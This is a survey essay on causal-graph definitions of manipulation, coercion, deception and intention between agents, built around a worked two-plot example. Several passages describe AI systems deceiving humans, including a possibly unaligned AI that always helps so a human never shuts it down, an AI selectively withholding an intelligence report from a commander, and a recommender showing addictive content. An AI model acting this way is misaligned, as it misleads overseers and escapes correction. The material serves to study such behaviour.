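# Manipulation, coercion, deception and legitimate influence between agents: causal definitions and philosophical accounts

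## Agents, causal graphs and a worked case

Agents, whether people, firms or AI systems, change one another's behaviour in many ways. One can inform another, lie to it, pay it, threaten it, or exploit a flaw in how it makes decisions. Most people judge these very differently. The objectionable kinds include deception, which causes a false belief; coercion, which gets compliance by threatening to make the alternatives worse; and manipulation, the hardest of the three to define, which bypasses, tricks or exploits the target's reasoning. Honest advice and fair offers usually count as legitimate. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about these abilities in AI agents, sorts them by how they reach the target's decision. Persuasion makes the requested action the one the target prefers, deception supplies false premises, and coercion makes refusing worse for the target. In each case the influencer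 works on the target's decision-making and does not physically force the result. From here on, S is the influencer and T is the target.

Designers of learning agents have a practical reason to want these distinctions made precise. Training makes an agent better at whatever its objective scores, and objectives rarely specify how a result should be achieved. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that picks posts for a user and is scored by clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that shift the user's opinions to make the clicks more predictable, but both can raise the score. To avoid manipulation, engineers need a way to decide whether a given system is manipulating in a given setting. A definition stated over a causal model provides this in principle. Once the model specifies which variables affect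 which, one can check whether the definition applies by calculation or, where the system can be run under altered conditions, by experiment.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Suppose that heavy rain comes one year in five, that it always floods a certain field and closes the road beside it, and that neither happens without rain. The graph is then two arrows, both starting at rain. Each node also comes with a probability distribution for its variable given its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

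$$\Pr(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i \Pr(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

A passer-by who sees the road closed can be sure that the field has flooded. A police officer who closes the road learns nothing about the field by doing so, and the chance of a flood stays at one in five. The officer's action is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. In the graph, this means cutting the arrows into that variable, fixing its value and leaving every other distribution unchanged. The standard notation, do(road = closed), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

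Questions about what would have happened need a richer model than an ordinary causal graph. Suppose a field flooded and a road closed, and we want to know whether the field would have flooded if the road had stayed open. Answering this requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of background variables that carry all the randomness. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out Pearl's three steps. We first update the background variables on what we observed (there was heavy rain), then make the intervention (open the road), and finally compute the result (the field still floods). This requires knowing the functions themselves, whereas an ordinary causal graph requires only probabilities.

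### From one decision-maker to several

A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker to the graph. Everitt and colleagues sort its nodes into decisions, utilities and everything else. Utilities have no outgoing arrows, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding. An early paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), gives a minimal example in which a system recommends calorie intake (its decision) to optimise the user's fitness (its utility). The click example has one more node, the user's opinion. The posts affect clicks both directly and through that opinion.

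The decision node has no distribution until the agent chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. The agent's task is to choose the rule with the highest expected utility. With that rule in place, the diagram is an ordinary causal model, and one can use it to answer all the questions above.

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, had already extended such diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, but did not require the arrows to be causal. Hammond and colleagues require causal arrows and call the result a causal game. A causal game whose randomness all comes from background variables is a structural causal game, which supports counterfactuals as well as interventions.

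Their running example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament, so the graph has an arrow to the firm's decision from the worker's decision but not from the worker's temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

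An agent's policy consists of all its decision rules. One rule the firm could have is "hire graduates and nobody else". A policy is a best response if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, no alternative would give the agent a higher expected utility. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the rest. When half of all workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium in the job market. In the first, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees (the worker's expected utility is 5). In the second, everybody goes because the firm hires every graduate and is less willing to hire anyone else (3.5). In the third, only some of the hard workers go (4). A question about what would happen in a game can therefore have several correct answers, one for each equilibrium, and a definition of influence has to specify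 which one it uses.

These definitions also apply to agents that learn by trial and error, as in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### What a decision rule depends on

A plain game graph shows what an agent sees when it acts, but not why the agent has its decision rule, and the reason matters a good deal for telling kinds of influence apart. A mechanised graph gives every variable one extra parent. This parent represents the decision rule if the variable is a decision, and otherwise the mechanism that determines how the variable depends on its other parents. Arrows into a rule node show what the agent takes into account in choosing the rule.

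*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%. If the cheese were on the left with probability 0.9 instead, and the mouse learned this, it would choose left. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule represents this dependence.

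Kenton and colleagues treat an agent as, roughly, something that adapts in this way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent on their account either, because it will not adapt to a changed world. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They also remark that people, who are nearly perfect agents in some contexts, are "manipulable like tools" in others.

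The extra nodes also distinguish two kinds of intervention. Agents can react to an intervention on a rule or mechanism, because it takes place before they settle their policies, but not to an intervention on an ordinary variable, which takes place afterwards. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this, it does best to hire everybody, because a degree no longer indicates temperament. Hammond and colleagues put the worker's expected utility in this case at 4.25. If the firm does not know and goes on hiring only graduates, the worker's expected utility under the same payoffs is 1.75.

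Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the structure of the game and all its probabilities, which is questionable in a theory of deception. T may still not know how a particular chance variable came out, so the framework allows for lies about facts, but it leaves much less room for T to be wrong about what sort of game it is in.

### Two plots of land

The following case is an invention, taken from none of these works, and it is deliberately small enough to serve as a test for any definition. T is choosing between two plots. Plot A is worth 3 to T and plot B is worth 2. S gains 2 if T takes B and nothing if T takes A. Left alone, T takes A. S can move T to B in five ways:

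1. Truth: plot A has flooded and is now worth 1. T does not know this, and S says so.
2. Lie: S says that plot A has flooded when it has not.
3. Offer: S pays T 1.5 if T takes B.
4. Threat: if T takes A, S will burn T's crops, which costs T 2 and S 0.5.
5. Bypass: S triggers a quirk in T that makes T pick B whatever the payoffs.

T takes B every time. The last column gives what T would have had if S had done nothing.

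| Version | T's payoff from A | T's payoff from B | S's payoff if T takes A | S's payoff if T takes B | T's payoff had S done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lie | 3 (T believes 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Offer | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Threat | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypass | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The truth leaves T with 2 where it would otherwise have had 1, and the offer leaves it with 3.5 where it would have had 3. The lie, the threat and the bypass all cost T 1 and bring S 2, so a definition that looked only at results could not tell these three apart. A loss to T is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing either. If plot A had some worse defect that neither party knew of, the lie would leave T better off and would still be a lie. (Whether "had S done nothing" is even the right comparison is disputed, above all for threats.)

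When plot A is dry, S can lie, pay, threaten or trigger the quirk. Paying nets S 0.5, and each of the other methods nets 2. A learning agent that maximised only S's payoff would therefore try paying, the one acceptable method, last, which is the same problem the designer has with clicks.

Two features of the case need support to survive equilibrium reasoning. The first is T's trust. S wants T on plot B whether or not plot A has flooded. If T knows this, it should expect S to report a flood every time and should ignore the report, whether true or false. For reports to matter, some speakers have to be honest whatever they stand to gain. Suppose plot A floods one year in five, nine speakers in ten report a flood only when there is one, and the tenth always reports one. T then hears of a flood 28% of the time, and the report is true in 20 of those 28 cases. Given the report, plot A is worth about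 1.57 to T on average, which is less than 2, so acting on the report is a best response, and a lying S can influence T because other speakers are honest. The table simplifies this by assuming that T fully believes the report.

The other is S's ability to bind itself. Once T has taken A, burning the crops costs S 0.5 and gains it nothing. The offer has the same weakness, because once T has taken B, S is 1.5 better off keeping the money. Game theorists deal with such cases through subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires best responses in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, use a game of deterrence to show how this excludes threats that a rational player would have no incentive to carry out. A T that reasoned this way would ignore both the threat and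 the offer and take plot A. So in the two-plot case, S's decision is a commitment made before T chooses. The deterrence game instead includes the decision whether to carry out the threat, but not the decision to issue it. That suits its purpose, but an account of coercion needs the commitment itself in the model, since that is what T responds to.

### The graph of the case

The graph has five nodes. One is a chance variable for whether plot A has flooded. $D_S$ is S's decision whether to do nothing or make its move, and $D_T$ is T's choice of plot. $U_S$ and $U_T$ are their utilities. The flood variable has an arrow to $D_S$, because S has seen the plot, and one to $U_T$, because a flood lowers what plot A is worth. It has no arrow to $D_T$, because T has not seen the plot. Arrows also run from $D_S$ to $D_T$ and from $D_T$ to each utility. The offer and the threat need two more arrows, from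 $D_S$ to $U_S$ and $U_T$, because payment and fire change what the plots are worth to both parties. Words and triggering the quirk don't change what the plots are worth, so they don't need these arrows.

The truth, the lie and the bypass all have the same graph, and the truth and the lie differ only in the value of the flood variable. The bypass's peculiarity shows up only in the mechanised version, when a payoff changes. If the value of plot B falls from 2 to 0 and T knows this before it settles its decision rule, then under the truth, the lie and the threat, T compares 1 with 0 and goes back to plot A. Under the offer it compares 3 with 1.5 and does the same. Under the bypass it still takes B. T's rule as a whole still depends on the payoffs, since T would choose sensibly if S left the quirk alone. But the part of the rule that covers a triggered quirk does not depend on them, so in that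 situation T's choice fails the test that the mouse passes.

All five versions contain the path $D_S \to D_T \to U_S$, from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. Two interventions confirm this. The first changes $D_S$ from "do nothing" to S's move, which changes T's choice from A to B. The second holds S's move fixed and changes $D_T$ directly from A to B, which raises S's payoff by 0.5 under the offer, 2.5 under the threat and 2 in the other three versions. The honest S therefore gains its 2 through T's decision, just as the liar does. The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive checks for a path of this shape.

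## When one agent has an incentive to control another's decision

The path $D_S \to D_T \to U_S$ shows that S might gain by changing T's choice. Whether it does depends on the payoffs and on how T responds, which the arrows don't specify. For models with one decision-maker, Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive to fill this gap.

### The definition

An agent can want to control something without being able to. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it, so he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather. He does have one on how green the grass is, because he cares about that and can change it.

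To state this exactly, let $D$ be the agent's decision, $X$ some other variable and $\mathcal{U}$ the agent's total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the agent's utility when $X$ takes that value while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually makes. Given what the agent has observed, written $\mathrm{pa}^D$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some choice $d$ makes these two quantities differ:

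$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Everitt and colleagues leave "some choice $d$" implicit, and Hammond and colleagues write it out. One can picture an agent with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility. An agent whose utility does not depend on $X$ therefore has no incentive on $X$, even if every optimal policy changes $X$ as a side effect.

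### The path test

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. The path is necessary because the agent's choice cannot change $X$ if there is no path from $D$ to $X$, and changing $X$ cannot affect utility if there is no path from $X$ to a utility node. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal for any numbers attached to the graph. This direction of the result, called soundness, guarantees that a designer who cuts every such path removes the incentive.

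The other direction (completeness) guarantees only that if the path exists, some set of numbers on that graph produces the incentive. The numbers in a particular case may not. Suppose T takes plot A whatever S does. T still sees S's move and T's choice still matters to S, so the graph has the path, but S has no incentive because T's choice does not respond to that move. The graph also cannot show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

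### The five versions with T's policy fixed

The definition covers a single decision-maker, so to apply it to the two plots we have to fix T's policy in advance. Suppose T takes plot A if S does nothing and plot B if S makes its move. T's decision is then an ordinary variable that depends on what S does.

S's optimal decision is to lie, which gets it 2. If T instead responded as if S had done nothing, while everything else responded to the lie, T would take plot A and S would get 0. Since 0 differs from 2, S has an instrumental control incentive on T's decision.

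For the other versions, the calculation gives the same differences as switching T's choice directly did: 2 for the truth and the bypass, 0.5 for the offer and 2.5 for the threat. The threat's figure is 0.5 more than S gains by threatening instead of doing nothing, because it includes the 0.5 S would lose by burning the crops if T refused.

So all five versions have the incentive. Ordinary trade does too. A baker bakes bread because customers will buy it, and the baker's income depends on their buying. An agent built to be helpful can also have such an incentive. Hammond and colleagues apply the path test to an assistance game, in which a robot and a human share the same rewards but only the human knows what they are. They treat the earlier moves as already made, so the robot has one decision left, and find that the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world.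 They expected this, because a robot without such an incentive would have no reason to do its job.

### When T adapts

Holding T's policy fixed is harmless if T will keep behaving the same way, but often it won't. *Incentives from a causal perspective* points out that the definition rests on a hypothetical change to the environment, and that other agents who knew of the change might well adjust to it. For instance, an adversary who learns that you have better information may become more cautious, which can leave you worse off than if you didn't have it. Kenton and colleagues use the single-decision test only when no other agent's rule, and no other mechanism, adapts to the relevant intervention.

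An analysis that ignores adaptation can find an incentive that isn't there or miss one that is. The trusting T above takes plot B whenever S reports a flood. If T knows that S wants it on plot B whether or not there is a flood, T will ignore the reports, and the incentive found with T's policy fixed will disappear. The opposite error occurs in actor-critic learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is a good score. Its utility does not depend on the state of the world through any path from its action, so it fails the single-agent test for an incentive on the state. But the critic adapts its scores to predict actual reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

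Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, offer a definition that lets T adapt. It starts from a Nash equilibrium and compares what T does there with what T would do if S switched to a worse policy and T adjusted. At an equilibrium $(\pi^S, \pi^T)$, S has an influence incentive on T's decision if S has some policy $\hat\pi^S$ that is not a best response to $\pi^T$, and

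$$D_T(\pi^S,\pi^T) \neq D_T(\hat\pi^S,\hat\pi^T) \quad \text{for every best response } \hat\pi^T \text{ to } \hat\pi^S$$

Their main example is a shutdown game. S is an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with humans or not. S knows which, but T, a human, does not. S chooses whether to help, and T sees this choice before deciding whether to shut S down. S gets 1 for acting in character (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and −1 for acting out of character. It also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if T shuts it down. T gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 for a mistake. At one equilibrium, S always helps, and T's policy is to shut S down only if it doesn't help, so T never shuts it down. S's expected utility is 10. If S always acted in character instead, its expected utility against the same policy would be only 1. T's best response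 to S acting in character is to shut S down whenever it doesn't help, which happens half the time. T's behaviour differs between the two cases, so S has an influence incentive at the equilibrium. Ward and colleagues build their definitions of incentives to signal and to deceive on the definition of an influence incentive.

Under this definition, S's power over T in the two-plot case depends on T's reasons for trusting S. If T knows that every speaker wants it on plot B, it ignores all reports and takes plot A, which is worth 2.6 on average when it floods one year in five. S then earns nothing under every policy, so it has no worse policy to compare with and no influence incentive.

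If nine in ten speakers are again honest and S is the tenth, T believes reports and takes plot B 28% of the time. If S kept silent, T would still believe the honest speakers but would take plot B only 18% of the time, so S has an influence incentive. S always reports a flood, which is true in wet years and a lie in dry ones, and the same incentive covers both the true reports and the lies.

The offer and the threat also qualify at the equilibria where they work, since S's worse policy is to do nothing, and T then takes plot A. The bypass qualifies only if the modeller stipulates that T cannot remove the quirk. If T could choose its whole decision rule, it would never choose to take plot B when S triggers the quirk, because plot A is worth more. The bypass then could not be part of an equilibrium.

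The word "incentive" is too strong for this definition, which an agent can meet without gaining anything from its influence. Ward and colleagues show this with a game, adapted from an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a diamond may or may not be in a vault. S, an AI system, is rewarded for giving an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for T, a human, to understand. S could instead say plainly whether the diamond is there, but it would get no reward. Speaking plainly is therefore a worse policy for S, and it would change what T believes and does, so S has an influence incentive on T's decision. But S's utility depends only on its own choice, so it gains nothing from T's confusion and has no instrumental control incentive on T's decision. Ward and colleagues intend this result because they want to include deception that arises as a side effect.

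A second case looks more like a defect. Suppose T's policy is to take plot A even if S threatens T. S then does best not to threaten, and T loses nothing by its policy because no threat comes, so this is an equilibrium. Threatening would be worse for S given T's policy, but T's best response to a policy of threatening would be to give in. S therefore has an influence incentive at an equilibrium where it leaves T alone. Subgame perfection would exclude this equilibrium by requiring T to respond well even to a threat it never expects to receive. Ward and colleagues say they want to add this refinement.

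### Four reasons to care about a decision

Neither definition specifies how S's move gets T to change its mind. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, come closer to doing so, though they set out to answer a different question: what has to be true of a game for an agent to care which action it takes? An agent cares, in this sense, if for at least one thing it might observe, two of its actions have different expected utilities. Pfeffer and Gal identify four patterns of paths. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turn these into a procedure that a computer can run on the graph. With S as the agent, they are roughly as follows:

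- Direct effect: a path runs from S's decision to S's utility without passing through anyone else's decision.
- Manipulation: S's decision affects T's utility by a route that does not go through T's decision. T takes this into account, and its response affects S's utility.
- Signalling: S knows something that matters to T, and its action can convey this to T, whose response affects S's utility.
- Revealing or denying: S controls whether T finds something out, whether or not S knows it too.

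Ward and colleagues give an example of the last pattern. An AI system in a nuclear command chain is trying to prevent a launch, and it decides whether to pass a human commander an intelligence report it has not read. It passes the report on if the commander would otherwise assume an attack is coming, and blocks it if the commander would otherwise assume there is none.

Pfeffer and Gal prove that these four patterns cover every situation in which an agent cares about its decision, if all agents play "well-distinguishing" strategies. An agent with such a strategy never responds to information that makes no difference to its utility. At least one Nash equilibrium always satisfies this condition. They also prove the converse, that where one of the patterns holds, some choice of numbers makes the agent care. This resembles the completeness result for the path test.

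*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) shows why the condition matters with a card game. Player A sees a card that is high, middle or low and can tell player B which it is, truthfully or not. B wins $30 for guessing the card correctly. A wins $10 if B guesses high, $5 for middle and $1 for low, whatever the card is. A has no reason to let the message depend on the card, so B ignores it, and A's decision fits none of the patterns. A self-interested speaker in the two-plot case is in A's position. However, the card game has another equilibrium, in which A always says "high" and B always believes it. B has no better information and so loses nothing by this, while A wins $10 every time. B's strategy is not well-distinguishing, so an agent can have influence at an equilibrium in a way that none of the patterns describes.

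The bypass fails the same condition more harmfully. Triggering the quirk gives T no information and does not change what either plot is worth, but T acts on it and ends up worse off. The bypass and the lie have the same graph, so a test on the graph alone would treat them alike. But the bypass works just as well if S has never seen the plot. Without the flood variable, none of the four patterns holds, so for a well-distinguishing T the quirk would do nothing and S would have no reason to trigger it.

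| Version | What S gains through T's choice, with T's policy fixed | Influence incentive when T adapts | Pfeffer and Gal's pattern for S's effect on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | Yes, if enough speakers are honest | Signalling |
| Lie | 2 | Yes, if enough speakers are honest | Signalling |
| Offer | 0.5 | Yes | Manipulation |
| Threat | 2.5 | Yes | Manipulation |
| Bypass | 2 | Only if T cannot remove the quirk | None, once the flood variable is gone |

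The last column almost reverses ordinary usage, since paying T counts as manipulation but exploiting a flaw in its decision-making does not. Pfeffer and Gal use the word in a purely technical sense, for influence that works by changing what the other agent stands to gain, so it covers wages, discounts and fines as well as threats. Other game theorists use it differently. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player compares moves by the worst payoff each could lead to. The other player reveals information that raises the worst payoff of one move, the cautious player switches to it, and the revealer gets 3 instead of 2. The paper calls this manipulation, but it is not manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense, because the revealer has changed only what the other player knows.

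The patterns can still help someone looking for misconduct. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, imagine an intelligence agency that may contain two confederates trying to subvert it. They argue that agents whose decisions show manipulation, signalling, or revealing and denying deserve more suspicion, and that the patterns also indicate which reports a confederate might have falsified. This narrows the search, but an honest analyst with something important to report would show a signalling pattern too.

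### Rewarding influence itself

Jaques and colleagues (2019) made causal influence on other agents' actions part of the reward for learning agents. Hammond and colleagues count this kind of social influence among the concepts that causal games can express. Such a reward gives S an instrumental control incentive on T's decision by construction, since S's utility now depends directly on how T responds. But in all five versions, T takes plot A if S does nothing and plot B if S makes its move, so a reward computed only from how T's actions vary with S's would be the same for a lie as for the truth. If an agent trained this way is honest, the reason must be the rest of its reward or how other agents react to being misled.

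### Unpursued incentives, side effects and missing variables

One objection to the whole approach is that agents do not always act on their incentives. A half-trained system may not have discovered that lying would increase its payoff. Under the definition, even an optimal agent can have an incentive that it does not act on. Suppose that S is fined 3 for lying about plot A. When the plot is dry, S's best policy is to say nothing, and it gets 0. If S still said nothing but T responded as if S had lied, T would take plot B and S would get 2 without paying the fine. Because S's payoff would change from 0 to 2, S has an instrumental control incentive on T's decision, even though its only optimal policy is to leave T alone.

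This would be a serious problem if the definition were meant to predict what S will do, but it is reasonable for a warning. S still has an interest in T's choice, and only the fine holds S back, which a designer would want to know before relying on the fine. The absence of an incentive is better evidence than its presence, because if no path runs from S's decision through T's to S's utility, no optimal policy gains anything by that route.

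Influence can also occur without an instrumental control incentive. Suppose S burns stubble on its own land, the smoke drives T from plot A to plot B, and S does not care which plot T uses. T is 1 worse off, as it is after the lie. The path test correctly shows no incentive on T's decision, because S's utility does not depend on it. The influence can be detected by checking whether S's decision changes T's, or by using the broader definition of Ward and colleagues. Someone who wants to prevent harm to T should check for influence as well as incentives. Whether S intended the effect is a separate question that needs its own definition.

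The result also depends on what the modeller puts in the graph. If the graph of the click example runs straight from posts to clicks, with no node for the user's opinion, it can't show an incentive to change that opinion. Everitt and colleagues admit that the modeller has to know the causal relationships, but reply that these often follow from design choices. For example, the people who build a recommender know what it observes and how it is scored. They are less likely to know how its posts affect a user's opinions.

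Leaving out a variable is less damaging than drawing a wrong arrow. If the modeller removes a node but redraws the arrows to preserve its indirect effects, the path test gives the same answer for every remaining node. Adding nodes can make the analysis more informative. For example, if the modeller adds T's belief about the flood between $D_S$ and $D_T$ and holds T's policy fixed, S has an instrumental control incentive on that belief under the truth and the lie. S has no such incentive under the offer, the threat or the bypass, which get T to plot B without changing what T believes about the flood. The analysis still doesn't distinguish the truth from the lie, because in both cases S gains 2 by getting T to believe that plot A has flooded.

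## Intended influence and side effects

If S keeps quiet only because of a fine, it still has an instrumental control incentive on T's choice, but it does not intend T to take plot B. This is because the incentive depends on what S would gain if T's choice changed, while intention depends on why S acted as it did. Since agents do not always act on their incentives, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats incentives and intent as separate ingredients of manipulation, along with covertness and harm.

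### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple test in which someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. The test fails when one action serves two purposes. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. He would plant it even if it could not affect Rufus, because it would still kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the test wrongly implies that he intends neither death.

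The solution is to consider sets of variables. An agent intends to affect a set of variables by an action when two conditions hold: some alternative action would be at least as good if those variables were certain to take the values the original action would give them, and no smaller set meets that condition. If both deaths would happen anyway, Louis loses nothing by staying at home. If only one would, he loses 50 by staying, so he intends to affect both. If Rufus's death were worth 100 to him and Sibella's nothing, it would be enough for Rufus's death to be certain, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

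Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the alternatives the action is compared with, called the reference set. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

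The definition so far identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to take. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value is possible given its action, and expects no other possible value to be better for the agent.

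Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in this addition: an agent can intend something it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend what it acted for. They imagine a recommender system that benefits when a user watches what it shows, and benefits even more when a user occasionally falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make users fall asleep. But sleep is the best possible value of a variable it intends to affect, so under the definition it intends users to fall asleep and does not intend them to watch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipate the second fault. They concede that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when results are uncertain, and that one might then count every reasonably good outcome instead of only the best. This change would not fix the first fault.

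### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

Ward and colleagues build their own definition in three steps. In the first, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends the payment but not the loss of the car.

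The next step is to allow for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and none of these reasons would be enough on its own. Keeping the money would be as good as giving it only if all three outcomes were guaranteed either way. Her donation also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but the set of guaranteed outcomes must be as small as possible, so it excludes being on the list.

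The last step excludes lucky outcomes. Suppose a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal gets lost and a submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy is glad of this but did not cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular settings, and the number of settings must also be as small as possible. A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables.

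Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative from the reference set and $\mathcal{U}$ the agent's total utility. Let $Y$ be a set of outcome variables and $W$ the settings in which each of them is guaranteed. The condition is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\,]$$

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative $\hat\pi$ if, in the settings $W$, the variables in $Y$ took the values they would have under $\pi$, while everything else followed from $\hat\pi$. If the inequality holds, and fails for any smaller choice of outcomes or settings, then the agent chose $\pi$ over $\hat\pi$ to cause those outcomes in those settings.

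The model in this definition represents the agent's beliefs. A case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why. A man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

In the two-plot case, with T's policy fixed, S's alternative is to do nothing, which earns it 0. If T were certain to take plot B anyway, S would earn 2 by doing nothing. That is as much as S earns from the truth, the lie, the threat or the bypass, and more than the 0.5 it earns from the offer. So S intends T to take plot B in all five versions.

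S does not intend T's loss in any of these cases. Suppose S did nothing and T kept plot A, but T's payoff was guaranteed to be 2, as it is after the lie. S would still get 0, so the guarantee would give it no reason to stop lying. The liar, the threatener and the exploiter of the quirk all harm T in the way Bob harms Alice. If S burns stubble and the smoke drives T to plot B, S does not even intend T to move. S also does not intend T to move when a fine keeps it silent. It earns 0 by staying silent, while lying would earn it −1, or −3 if T were certain to stay on plot A.

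### Means, ends and missing nodes

Requiring the smallest possible set can exclude outcomes that the agent seems to intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in their own definition, and the later definition shares it. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they lead to raises it by another 10. If the grades are guaranteed, the job follows and the student has no reason to study, but if only the job is guaranteed, studying is still worthwhile for the grades. The definition therefore implies that the student intends the grades but not the job, which seems wrong. The modeller can fix this by adding a node for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring and attaching the first 10 units of utility to that node instead of to the grades. The smallest sets are then the grades alone, or the accomplishment and the job together,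 so the job also counts as intended.

In a variant of the trolley problem, what someone intends also depends on the modeller's choice of nodes. A person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate nodes for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If a single node covers both, the person intends the death as well.

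Logics of intention face a similar difficulty. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that such a logic should not make agents intend everything they know to be equivalent to what they intend, because people do not intend all the side effects they foresee. A causal model can distinguish intended outcomes from foreseen side effects only when those outcomes have their own nodes.

### The recommender with numbers

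Ward and colleagues' main example is a fuller version of the recommender. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. The recommender observes each user's taste and can show comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch anything that suits their taste and anything addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. A helpful policy shows users the genre they like, and a manipulative policy shows everyone addictive content. Both policies get the maximum score of 1.

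Suppose the recommender follows the manipulative policy. To find out why, we must compare it with a policy that earns less. The helpful policy earns 1 with nothing guaranteed, so comparing with it would leave the smallest set of outcomes empty. Showing everybody comedy earns 0.5. Comedy fans watch anyway, so guaranteeing that drama fans watch is enough to raise this to 1. Under this comparison, the recommender intends drama fans to watch. Showing everyone the genre they don't like earns 0, so the guarantee must cover both groups. Under this second comparison, the recommender intends everyone to watch. Users who fall asleep with the app running would count as watching whatever it had shown them, so they need no guarantee. The recommender does not intend their "watching", which corrects the earlier fault.

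The helpful policy also earns 1 and gets everyone to watch, so the same calculation gives it the same intended outcome as the manipulative policy. The intention to get a result from someone therefore does not distinguish help from manipulation, or S's true report from its lie.

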